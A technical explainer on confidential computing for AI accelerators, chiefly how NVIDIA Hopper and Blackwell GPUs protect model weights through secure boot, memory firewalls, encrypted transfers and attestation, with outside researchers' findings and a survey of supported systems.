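# Which AI accelerators support confidential computing: NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs, AWS Trainium and Inferentia, AMD GPUs and custom chips

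## What must a chip do to offer confidential computing?

Confidential computing protects data and code while a computer processes them, so that the people who run the computer can neither read nor alter them. It started on ordinary processors (CPUs), with Arm's TrustZone in 2004, Intel's SGX in 2015 and AMD's SEV in 2017, according to elsiejang1's early 2026 explainer, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models, gained it much later. In July 2023, NVIDIA shipped the feature on its H100, the first graphics processing unit (GPU) to have it. Support varies widely among other accelerators, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's GPUs and custom chips.

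For an AI developer, the data most worth protecting are a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model can do. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without restrictions, remove its safety measures and tune it for harmful purposes, all for a tiny fraction of what training cost. But a developer that serves its model from a rented data centre has to put a copy of the weights on machines that someone else administers.

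### Why encrypted weights are still exposed

Disk and network encryption are routine, and they protect a model's weights in storage and on the way to a data centre. They don't protect the weights while the model runs, because an accelerator cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The weights must stay in working memory in readable form for as long as the model is answering prompts.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted data. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, rates it as slow and tightly limited in data size. The Consortium adds that the technique cannot by itself ensure that a machine carried out the correct operations. Large models therefore have to rely on hardware for protection.

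On a conventional server, several layers of the system can read the working memory. The operating system manages the memory of every program. The hypervisor beneath it, which divides one physical server among several virtual machines, can access all of them. Cloud providers add their own administrative tools. Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which technicians can log in and reach everything in the machine. An administrator, or an intruder who takes over any one of these layers, can therefore copy a model's weights without breaking any encryption. The operating system, the hypervisor and the people who control them are usually called the host. The operator is the company that runs the data centre, which may be different from the company that owns the model.

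### What counts as confidential computing

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data during processing by running the work inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated area of a machine that gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside it, or alter the code that runs there. The Consortium's list of possible outsiders includes other programs on the machine, the host operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

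The Consortium's definition covers any kind of processor, and the Consortium mentions GPUs and network cards as examples. The definition also allows techniques other than encryption, so a chip that blocks outside access to its memory without encrypting it can qualify. The Consortium excludes TEEs whose root of trust exists only in software. It added the word "attested" in the November 2022 revision, so a chip that isolates its memory but cannot prove this to anyone no longer qualifies.

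A root of trust is a component or key, fixed in the hardware, from which all checks of a chip's identity and firmware start. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on a GPU. The manufacturer fuses a key into the chip, and during start-up the hardware runs only firmware the manufacturer has signed, a procedure called secure boot. Each layer then verifies the layer above it. The checks begin in the hardware because a flaw low in this chain undermines everything above it.

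The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On a conventional cloud server it includes the hypervisor, the host operating system and the provider's staff. A TEE removes these from the TCB, leaving the chip, its firmware and whatever software the owner of the weights chooses to run inside. The owner must still trust the chip vendor's design, manufacturing and handling of signing keys, and vendors do discover flaws in their own firmware. The Consortium describes a remedy called TCB recovery, in which the vendor updates the changeable part of the TCB, the unchangeable part secures the update, and later reports from the chip prove that the fix is in place.

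On CPUs, the form of TEE that matters most for AI is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, divides a virtual machine's memory into shared pages, which host software can access, and private pages, which the processor encrypts with keys unique to that virtual machine (AMD, 2023). A table records who owns each page in the system, and the hardware checks it when translating memory addresses. If the hypervisor tampers with the entry for a page already in use, the hardware clears a flag that the hypervisor cannot set again, and the next access from inside the virtual machine raises an error.

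Intel's version, TDX, likewise isolates whole virtual machines. The older SGX isolates only selected code and data within an application, so developers must write or modify their programs to use it. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server CPUs and concentrate on TDX (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*).

### How the owner releases the key

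Attestation is a signed, remotely verifiable report of which hardware and software are running. For model weights, it is mainly used for key release, in which the owner hands over the key to the encrypted weights only after the report passes inspection. The procedure builds on the attestation exchange that the Consortium describes and runs roughly as follows.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the data centre. The key stays on a server that the owner controls, so the operator holds only ciphertext.
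2. The operator starts the TEE. The owner's key server opens a secure channel to it and sends a challenge, typically a fresh random number.
3. The trusted hardware gathers measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, software and settings in use. It signs them together with the challenge.
4. The key server verifies the signature and confirms that the report contains the challenge, which rules out an old recording. It then compares the measurements with a set of reference values known to be good.
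5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key through a channel that ends inside the TEE. If anything differs, the key stays where it is.
6. Software inside the TEE decrypts the weights. Readable copies exist only within the boundary.

The channel in step 5 has to end inside the attested TEE because a dishonest host could otherwise pass along a genuine report and collect the key itself. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can produce convincing reports for a machine with no protection, so the Consortium requires attestation schemes to support revocation, meaning that verifiers stop accepting signatures from compromised keys. The chip vendor usually supplies the reference values in step 4. A cloud company that designs its own accelerators is both vendor and operator, so it vouches for machines it runs itself, and the proof gives less assurance to a customer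 who is worried about that company.

### Why a CPU enclave is not enough

Even after the key release has worked and the weights sit decrypted in a CVM's private memory, the model still cannot run at a useful speed. The CPU only coordinates the work, while the accelerator does the arithmetic and needs the weights in its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as its processor. The weights therefore have to cross the link between CPU and accelerator into memory that the CPU's protections do not cover. If the host can read that memory, it can copy the weights. elsiejang1 reports that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs came to the same conclusion in a 2025 white paper on running models confidentially. They prefer an accelerator with native support for confidential computing, which receives the weights in encrypted form and decrypts them internally.

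The CVM's own defences create a second obstacle. SEV-SNP treats device access like access by host software, so it keeps devices out of private memory. Data can pass only through a bounce buffer in shared memory, where host software can read all the traffic. This is acceptable for a disk or network card, because software can encrypt the data before the device handles it. An accelerator has to compute on unencrypted data, so it must take part in the encryption itself, with its own keys and its own way to prove what it is.

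### Extending the boundary to a device

The industry's standard method for this is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which governs how a device enters the trust boundary of a CVM. TDISP is an optional extension of PCI Express (PCIe), the standard for connecting a CPU to its devices. It took almost two years to develop, according to Solomon (2023) in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the link.

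AMD, which helped write TDISP, describes the sequence. A security module on the CPU side opens an authenticated session with a matching module on the device, and the two agree on keys for the link. The device then enters a locked state. It cannot transfer data in this state, and any change to a setting that affects security either fails or triggers an error, so the software in the CVM can inspect the device without interference. The software checks the certificates that identify the device and its maker, a signed report on the device's firmware and configuration, and a description of how the hypervisor has mapped the device's control registers into memory. The device moves to a running state only after the CVM accepts all this. It can then access private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. When the CVM has finished, the device must erase any private data before the host can assign it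 to someone else.

Letting the host's operating system install the link keys would defeat the purpose. As Williams explains in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, a note accompanying changes to the Linux kernel, the host is outside the CVM's trust domain, and the CVM needs something other than the host to certify the device. Firmware in a separate coprocessor does this on AMD machines, and software in a protected mode of the CPU does it on Intel machines.

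With IDE, only the CPU's PCIe port and the device hold the keys. A switch on the route, a rogue device or a person probing the wires gets only ciphertext, and both ends detect any alteration. IDE does not protect data inside the device, so TDISP requires the device to isolate the customer's data internally, which the CPU cannot do for it. An accelerator that left its HBM open to the host's driver would leak the weights however strong the link encryption was.

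Adoption has been slow, partly because the CPU, the accelerator and any switch between them all need support. Linux added PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released on 8 February 2026 according to Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026), but at first only for AMD's CPUs. Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM* proposed code for the second of four planned phases, the procedure for locking and accepting a device. Direct access to private memory and full device attestation were still to come. In March, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM* submitted link encryption code for Intel's equivalent, TDX Connect. The rest of TDX Connect depends on this encryption, and in October Intel had still given no availability date. A server may therefore be unable to use TDISP yet, even if its CPU or accelerator supports it.

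### Six questions to put to any accelerator

The requirements so far can be summarized as six questions, each tied to a particular attacker. The Consortium's definition requires a hardware root of trust, memory that the host cannot access, and attestation. A chip also needs encrypted links if weights travel over wires or through buffers that an outsider can reach. Memory encryption adds further protection, but the definition does not require it.

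1. Does the chip have its own root of trust and secure boot? These stop an attacker who loads altered firmware, whether a malicious administrator or someone who tampered with the hardware in transit. They also supply the identity on which attestation rests.

2. Does the hardware block the host from the accelerator's memory? This stops the operating system, the hypervisor, the administrators and any intruder who has taken their place. The block has to cover debugging ports and the management controller as well as the ordinary driver, since any of them could otherwise serve as a way in. A chip that fails here exposes the weights to exactly the people whom confidential computing is supposed to exclude.

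3. Is the link to the CPU encrypted? Encryption here stops host software that reads the shared buffers. It also stops a person who attaches a bus analyser, a common piece of test equipment that records everything crossing a PCIe connection.

4. Are the links between accelerators encrypted? A large model does not fit on one chip, so its weights and intermediate results are spread over several chips that exchange data constantly. The attacker in this case is someone who can tap those connections or who controls a switch between the chips. For a small model on a single accelerator the question does not arise.

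5. Can an outside customer verify the chip's attestation? This stops an operator that misstates which hardware or software it is running. Checks that a cloud company performs on its own machines may be excellent, but they protect the customer only if the customer can see signed evidence and tie key release to it. Otherwise the customer has the operator's word.

6. Does the chip encrypt the memory itself? This stops a person with physical access who reads the memory directly, for example by removing memory modules and recovering their contents. Blocking the host, as in question 2, is a matter of access control and leaves the stored data readable to anyone who gets around the controls. HBM is harder to tap than memory modules on a circuit board because it shares a package with the processor, so a vendor can reasonably argue that access control is enough against ordinary intruders. The argument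 is weaker against a state with a laboratory.

Even good answers to all six questions don't cover every attacker. The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model excludes long or invasive physical attacks, such as scraping a chip open or examining it under an electron microscope, and attacks that only shut a service down. It also assumes there are no exploitable side channels, which are indirect signals, such as power use or timing, from which an observer can infer secrets. In the Consortium's example, a processor draws more power for some bits of a secret key than for others, and an attacker with a power meter recovers the whole key without reading the protected memory.

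## How does an NVIDIA GPU keep model weights from its host?

In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU blocks the host from accessing most of its memory, and hardware on the chip encrypts data leaving that memory. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the H100, and its later Blackwell GPUs work this way. The GPU's NVIDIA driver has to run in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), so the server also needs a CPU with a technology such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. In the basic arrangement, the hypervisor assigns one whole GPU to one CVM.

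The design grew out of copy protection for films. Earlier NVIDIA GPUs could set aside a region of memory for decrypted video frames. The display engine could send those frames to a screen, but the hardware stopped any other engine that read the region from writing outside it. NVIDIA first tested the idea for general computing with Microsoft, on its Ampere generation. That version kept data secret but did not hide the program code or prevent tampering. The H100 added both protections.

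NVIDIA publishes overviews of its confidential computing system but keeps most of the firmware closed. Much of what outsiders know about how the system works comes from one team at IBM Research and Ohio State University. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design from open-source driver code, patents and experiments on H100s. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) revised and extended that account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Four parts of the GPU provide most of the protection.

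| Part of the GPU | Job in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the firmware of the GSP |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up the protected memory, checks signed commands and wipes memory after use |
| Copy engines | Move bulk data in and out of protected memory, decrypting and encrypting it on the way |

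How the processors divide the work is partly uncertain. For example, SEC2 handles the attestation report according to NVIDIA's patents, but NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that the FSP does. This difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

### Locking the GPU

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on each H100, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one, according to Nertney (2023) in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. For Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) describes a fused signing key that software, firmware and the host can never read. This key proves the chip's identity. To encrypt the data, the GPU creates new keys for each session.

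Confidential mode is meant to exclude the host, but the host's administrator controls it, either with a PCIe command or through the baseboard management controller. A change to the mode takes effect only after the GPU resets. During the reset, a lock blocks access to the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it, along with the registers and the smaller memories on the chip. If the host turns the mode off while a model is running, the weights are therefore erased before the host can read them. The attestation report shows if the host never turned the mode on.

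As the GPU starts, each piece of firmware checks the next. Some boards carry a separate security chip made by Microchip, which checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's permanent boot code checks it again. The FSP then starts the GSP, whose firmware ships with the NVIDIA driver. The driver loads two firmware images into unprotected system memory and sends the FSP the address, hash and signature of the first. The FSP copies that image, verifies the signature and lets it run. The first image then copies and verifies the second, which manages the GPU from then on. Since each check applies to a copy inside the GPU, the host cannot swap the firmware after it has passed.

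The GSP then starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe this step, which happens entirely inside the chip. They found signs in the driver code that the order can also be reversed on Blackwell, with SEC2 starting the GSP.

Signature checks alone would accept any firmware NVIDIA has ever signed, including an old version with a known vulnerability. The GPU therefore also measures the firmware it loads, a feature NVIDIA introduced with Hopper. It combines some of these measurements with its fused secret to derive the attestation key that signs its reports, so different firmware leads to a different key.

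The GPU also uses a firewall to limit what the host can access. A host normally reaches a PCIe device through base address registers (BARs). On an NVIDIA GPU, one BAR gives access to the control registers and another to the memory. In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory, for example 90%, as a compute protected region, and the firewall stops the host from reaching that region through the BAR. The firewall also hides most of the control registers from the host.

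Gu and colleagues tested the register part of this firewall by acting as a hostile host. Their program read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned a non-zero value. This is good evidence that the firewall works as NVIDIA describes, but it doesn't prove that the remaining registers are harmless. NVIDIA has not documented what they do, and the researchers asked the company to explain them.

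The GPU also blocks less obvious ways for data to leak. It gives the management controller only anonymous information about the card's health and disables the debugging port. It also disables its performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing. A developer mode keeps the counters available, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

Under a rule that comes from the old video protection, a compute engine that has used the protected region faults if it tries to access memory anywhere else. Of the engines that ordinary programs can use, only the copy engines may write outside the region, and their hardware encrypts whatever they take out. A faulty program running on the GPU therefore cannot simply write readable weights to memory that the host can see.

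### Agreeing on keys

The GPU and the driver in the CVM now need shared keys that the host does not have, although all their messages pass through the host. They open a session under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted connections. The driver starts the exchange and the GSP responds. In a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, each side sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with its own private value. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out even after recording every message.

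The two sides derive 44 keys from this master secret on an H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight logical copy engines. For each engine, ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel each have one key for incoming data and one for outgoing data.

A key exchange alone does not show who is at the other end, so the host could pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, and read everything in between. The driver therefore authenticates the GPU by its certificates and fetches the attestation report over the new session. The GPU must reset and wipe itself before it can open a second session, so a host cannot detach a GPU that still holds weights from one CVM and connect to it from another.

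### How the weights travel

Suppose the owner's key server has checked the machine and released the key to the encrypted weights. The steps below apply the data path described in NVIDIA's documents to a block of weights.

1. Software in the CVM decrypts the block. The readable weights now lie in the CVM's private memory, which the CPU protects from the host.
2. CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which programs use the GPU, encrypts the block again with a session key that it shares with one of the copy engines. The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, which also produces an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key and on every bit of the ciphertext.
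3. CUDA places the ciphertext and the tag in a bounce buffer, which the host can read or change, but without the key.
4. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext across the PCIe link.
5. The copy engine computes the tag for itself. If the host has altered anything, the tags differ and the transfer fails with an error. If they match, the engine decrypts the block and writes the readable weights into the protected region of the HBM.
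6. The GPU's compute cores read the weights from HBM at full speed and run the model.
7. To return a result, a copy engine encrypts it with the key for outgoing data and writes it to a bounce buffer. Software in the CVM verifies and decrypts it, then encrypts it once more for the network.

The weights normally make this journey once, when the model loads. After that, the traffic consists mostly of prompts, results and commands.

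Encryption and tags alone would not stop a host from recording a valid message and sending it again. To prevent this, AES-GCM takes a 96-bit initialization vector along with the key, and the vector changes with every message. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each side keeps its own count and that the receiver ignores any vector sent with the message. By the time a repeated message arrives, the count has changed, so the tag no longer matches. Changing the vector also makes identical blocks produce different ciphertexts.

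No key should encrypt an unlimited amount of data, because a very large volume of ciphertext gives an eavesdropper a slight statistical advantage. NVIDIA's software can replace keys during a session, but as of August 2025 this was unsupported on single Blackwell GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). It was also unsupported in a multi-GPU Hopper mode, for which NVIDIA advises restarting the CVM to get new keys.

The queues that hold commands for the GPU normally sit in memory that both the CPU and GPU can write to. In confidential mode, the sensitive queues have to move into the protected region, where the CPU cannot write. Gu and colleagues worked out how the driver handles this for unified virtual memory, the system that moves data automatically between CPU and GPU memory. The driver first leaves a signed list of set-up commands in shared memory. SEC2 checks the signature and uses the commands to create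 16 pairs of channels inside the protected region. One channel in each pair repeatedly decrypts the next batch of commands and runs it, while the other tracks progress and restarts the cycle. Everything after the first signed list can therefore reach the GPU encrypted.

TDISP and IDE would make the bounce buffers unnecessary. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described this as a future option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs. Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes, report that both Hopper and Blackwell still used only bounce buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

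When the work ends, the GPU destroys its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can give it to another customer.

### What the attestation report proves

The verifier, the software that checks a GPU, starts with the GPU's identity. It collects five certificates that form a chain from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. An attacker might have tampered with the driver, so the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

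The verifier then checks the GPU's current state. It obtains a report containing a fresh random number and up to 64 measurements, all signed with the attestation key. Measuring every register and memory cell would be impractical, so NVIDIA selected the registers that matter most for security. The report also includes the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. NVIDIA publishes a signed file of reference measurements for each driver and VBIOS release, and the verifier compares the report with the files for both versions.

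A customer can check the evidence with a local verifier inside the CVM or send it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which Nertney presents as the main method. The local verifier still contacts NVIDIA for revocation data and reference measurements. A machine with no outside connection can use stored copies instead, but it may then accept a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked.

The driver accepts no work until the verifier or the user sets a "ready" flag after a successful check. The flag alone gives the owner of the weights little assurance, because software in the CVM sets it. The owner also needs the CPU's attestation to show that the CVM is running the right software. NVIDIA's remote service can check evidence from the CPU and GPU together, and NVIDIA describes releasing the model decryption keys into the CVM as the next step.

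Attestation usually happens once, at start-up. The hardware prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset, and a reset erases the weights, which reduces the risk of checking only once. NVIDIA still recommends repeating attestation regularly.

### What the owner must take on trust

NVIDIA makes the chip, fuses its key into it, signs its firmware, issues its certificates and publishes the measurements that count as correct. NVIDIA's licence terms define the product as its Attestation Suite used with its data-centre driver and CUDA toolkit (NVIDIA, 2026). A report that matches NVIDIA's measurements therefore shows that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. Outsiders can't inspect most of that firmware.

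The owner can partly reduce this dependence by running its own verifier instead of trusting the remote service's result. It could also keep its own list of approved measurements, so that new firmware fails the check until the owner accepts it. This would help if someone stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or forced the company to use them, and produced altered firmware with matching reference measurements. It would not help against a back door in the silicon or in firmware already on the list.

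The owner also depends on the CPU vendor. The CVM holds the weights in readable form before they reach the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into the CVM can defeat the GPU's protections without attacking the GPU. Researchers have found a series of flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX.

### Why the GPU does not encrypt its HBM

Unlike a CVM's private memory, an H100's HBM is not encrypted, so only access control protects the weights stored there. NVIDIA's release notes for the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, don't mention memory encryption.

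NVIDIA argues that the GPU's memory can go unencrypted because it sits inside the processor's package, where it is hard to tap. An attacker would have to open the package and probe very dense connections through several protective layers, ideally while the chip is running. Gu and colleagues consider this technically hard and very likely to ruin the chip. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU use its full memory bandwidth.

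NVIDIA promises protection only from "basic physical attacks" and puts sophisticated ones out of scope. The risk of ruining a chip may not deter a state much, because every server that runs the model holds the same weights and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The weights behind the GPU's firewall are also unencrypted, so the host could read them if a flaw let it through.

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses memory chips outside the processor's package, and NVIDIA states that the card encrypts traffic between the processor and this memory in confidential mode. The H100 does not offer this protection. The release notes give no details of the encryption, such as whether it also detects tampering.

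### What outside researchers found exposed

For the *Demystified* study, Gu and colleagues used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a CVM. They modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers to log traffic with the GPU, and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host could. To study the closed-source CUDA software, they replaced the encryption library it calls with a version that recorded each use. They also deliberately caused memory faults to see how the GPU reported them.

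The clearest leak was in the driver's commands to the GSP. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the surrounding metadata readable, including sequence numbers, sizes and the pointers that mark the next item in the queue. The host can easily find these structures through a table that lists their memory addresses. The table's first entry is its own address, so a program can find it by scanning memory for a page that begins that way. When a command takes up more than one slot in the queue, the host can infer its type with high accuracy. It could also alter the pointers and perhaps cause the GPU to skip, repeat or reorder commands.

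The host can also read and change the pointers of SEC2's command queue and the signals that report finished work. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so it cannot hide those signals. It checks signatures on the commands themselves, so it should reject forged commands if an attacker redirects the queue to them. In 2025, Gu and colleagues concluded that such an attack could only disrupt service, which confidential computing does not try to prevent. In 2026, however, they counted the exposure as a breach of confidentiality and a partial weakness in integrity. The host can also falsify the signal that SEC2 has finished wiping a piece of memory, although the researchers did not show that this leaves any data behind.

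The third finding was that a host can estimate how much data moves between the driver and the GSP by timing the transfers. The team recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of a CVM, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. The researchers recommended encrypting the metadata and making operations take a constant time.

None of this exposed any weights, keys or prompts. The leaks reveal what the GPU is doing and when, which might help an attacker who combines them with another flaw. The researchers could not check the most important route, the CUDA code that transfers the weights. They saw CUDA fetch the copy-engine keys but could not watch it use them on the data. Their 2026 paper lists the security of that path as unknown and offers only reasoned speculation about how it works. The claim that weights are always encrypted when they cross the PCIe link therefore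 still relies on NVIDIA's own assurance.

The team reported its findings to NVIDIA's product security group, but neither paper includes a reply from the company. The 2026 paper is a fuller analysis by largely the same authors on the same hardware, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Answers to the six questions

The table covers a single Hopper or Blackwell GPU. The outside tests apply only to the H100, so the answers for Blackwell rely on NVIDIA's documentation.

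| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Own root of trust and secure boot? | Yes, with a fused key and firmware that NVIDIA signs | NVIDIA documents it; Gu and colleagues traced the start-up sequence except for the start of SEC2 |
| Host blocked from the accelerator's memory? | Yes, for the protected region, which is most of the memory | NVIDIA documents it; the register scan supports it, with 1,042 locations unexplained |
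| Encrypted link to the CPU? | Yes for data, through bounce buffers; some metadata stays readable | NVIDIA documents the encryption; outsiders confirmed it for management traffic but could not check CUDA's path |
| Encrypted links between accelerators? | Does not arise for one GPU; with several, Blackwell encrypts NVLink and Hopper does not | NVIDIA documents it |
| Attestation that an outside customer can verify? | Yes, with a local verifier or NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA documents it; Gu and colleagues examined the reports and certificates |
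| Encrypted memory? | No for the H100's HBM, and none documented for the B200; yes for the external memory of the RTX PRO 6000 | NVIDIA's documentation |

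## Which NVIDIA systems support it, at what scale and cost?

NVIDIA documents confidential mode for up to eight GPUs in one server. Its Blackwell servers encrypt the traffic between those GPUs, but its older Hopper servers leave it unencrypted. NVIDIA has also announced protection for a rack of 72 GPUs in its newest generation, Rubin, but its detailed support lists don't include Rubin. Confidential mode reduces the speed of serving a model by a few per cent with well-tuned software, and by a third or more with some ordinary configurations.

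The number of GPUs matters because a large model needs several of them. The weights of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters, occupy about 397 GB at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and a B200 has about 183 GB that programs can use, so the weights alone need at least five H100s or three B200s. The model also needs memory for the data it builds up while answering.

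Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model among GPUs, gives each GPU a slice of every layer. At each layer, the GPUs must add up their partial results, an operation called an all-reduce, before any of them can continue. These intermediate results, or activations, carry the content of prompts and answers, so anyone who can read the links between GPUs can spy on users.

Weights also cross the links if software loads them onto one GPU and then sends them to others, or if a training run splits one copy across several GPUs and reassembles each layer when needed. An eavesdropper who captures activations also gets matching inputs and outputs for parts of the model, which could in principle help reconstruct weights that never crossed a link.

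### What NVIDIA supports, and since when

| System | Largest confidential unit | Links between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | One GPU | Not used | Documented; H100 in general release since April 2024 |
| Eight H100s or H200s (Protected PCIe) | Eight GPUs | Unencrypted | Documented; general release April 2025, driver 570 |
| B200, RTX PRO 6000 | One GPU | Not used | Documented; general release August 2025, driver 580 |
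| HGX B200 | Eight GPUs | Encrypted | Documented; works with driver 590, in production by March 2026 |
| HGX B300 | Eight GPUs | Encrypted | Documented in 2026; outsiders have tested it with driver 595 |
| GB200, GB300 | None documented | Unknown | One server maker advertises support for GB300 |
| DGX Spark | None | None | Absent from NVIDIA's support lists |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Announced January 2026; no detailed support list |

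HGX is NVIDIA's name for the eight-GPU board that server makers build into their machines. People outside NVIDIA have measured the speed of most documented modes, but they did not try to break the protection in those tests.

Protected PCIe was NVIDIA's first way to protect a model spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA released it for servers with eight H100s or H200s. The operator assigns all eight GPUs to one CVM, together with the four NVSwitches, the chips that route traffic between the GPUs. Data still passes between CPU and GPU through encrypted bounce buffers, but NVIDIA removed encryption from the NVLink connections between GPUs to improve performance, reasoning that no other customer shares them. Someone who taps these links on the board can therefore read the data. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so the customer can check the whole assembly.

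According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the mode also works only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches, and only with NVIDIA's own communication library. NVIDIA then supported only one Blackwell GPU per CVM, so for a time customers could run larger confidential models on the older chips than on Blackwell.

Blackwell's eight-GPU mode became usable with driver 590, sometime between October 2025 and 3 March 2026. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one respondent promised the feature for an upcoming release, and a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with version 590. NVIDIA had added support for the mode to its attestation tools in October 2025, before the driver was ready. On 3 March 2026, Corvex (2026), an AI cloud company, announced that it was running B200 servers in production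 with encrypted links and attestation of both CPU and GPU.

The best documentation of B300 support comes from NVIDIA's package for running confidential containers, which are applications isolated in their own CVMs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list the B200 in version 1.0.0 and add the B300 in version 1.1.0, each with one or several GPUs. Driver 595.71.05, which several of the 2026 speed tests used, dates from 28 April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

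Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts data before it enters NVLink, so the switches carry only ciphertext. This takes the switches out of the trusted computing base and lets several customers share them. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran two customers' confidential workloads side by side on a B300 server, with two GPUs each. Each customer saw only its own GPUs, and data moved between a customer's two GPUs at 510 GB/s. The server could be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. For its container package, however, NVIDIA requires every GPU on the server to go to a single confidential virtual machine (CVM). Customers also cannot share a single GPU, because NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* rules out both of the company's methods for splitting a GPU in confidential mode.

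Yin and Wang also found a gap in the attestation. The host runs a program called Fabric Manager, which decides how the switches route traffic. The customer can check that the links are healthy, but gets no signed evidence of which version of Fabric Manager is running or how it has set the routes. With encryption, a dishonest operator should only be able to misdirect or drop ciphertext. But the customer still has to trust the host for part of the system, which is unnecessary with a single GPU.

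### Grace Blackwell and Rubin racks

GB200 and GB300 systems connect Blackwell GPUs to NVIDIA's Grace CPU, often in racks of 72 GPUs. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing on its GB300 rack, but NVIDIA's support lists include neither system, and the only CPUs on them are from AMD and Intel. Confidential mode on a current GPU depends on a CVM, so having a Blackwell GPU is not enough. Without documentation of a confidential mode that covers both the Grace CPU and the GPUs, a buyer should treat these racks as unsupported. The same applies to DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that also combines a Blackwell GPU with an Arm-based CPU.

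The Vera Rubin NVL72 is supposed to close this gap. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026, with systems due from partners in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. It combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 of NVIDIA's Vera CPUs and, according to VentureBeat, encrypts data on every bus and across the whole NVLink network. A model owner would then depend on NVIDIA to protect both the CPU and the GPU, whereas today it can pair an NVIDIA GPU with an AMD or Intel CPU.

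Rubin hardware is already running. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has published benchmark results from it and that Google Cloud's first Rubin instance is serving a London start-up, but neither is evidence that anyone has turned on confidential mode. NVIDIA's confidential computing overview lists Rubin as a supported platform but refers readers elsewhere for the supported configurations. NVIDIA has announced the rack-scale protection, but no one has published a test of its security or speed.

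TDISP, the planned replacement for bounce buffers, is at a similar stage. In May 2026, Yin and Wang still listed it as future work. A month later, Verma and Drean (2026) wrote in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that it still needed support elsewhere, including in the Linux kernel. No NVIDIA GPU is publicly known to use it in production.

### Confidential mode without a virtual machine

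NVIDIA now also offers "confidential bare metal" for AI labs that want to run their models on someone else's premises. The lab rents or installs a dedicated machine, then operates and verifies it without having to trust the infrastructure provider.

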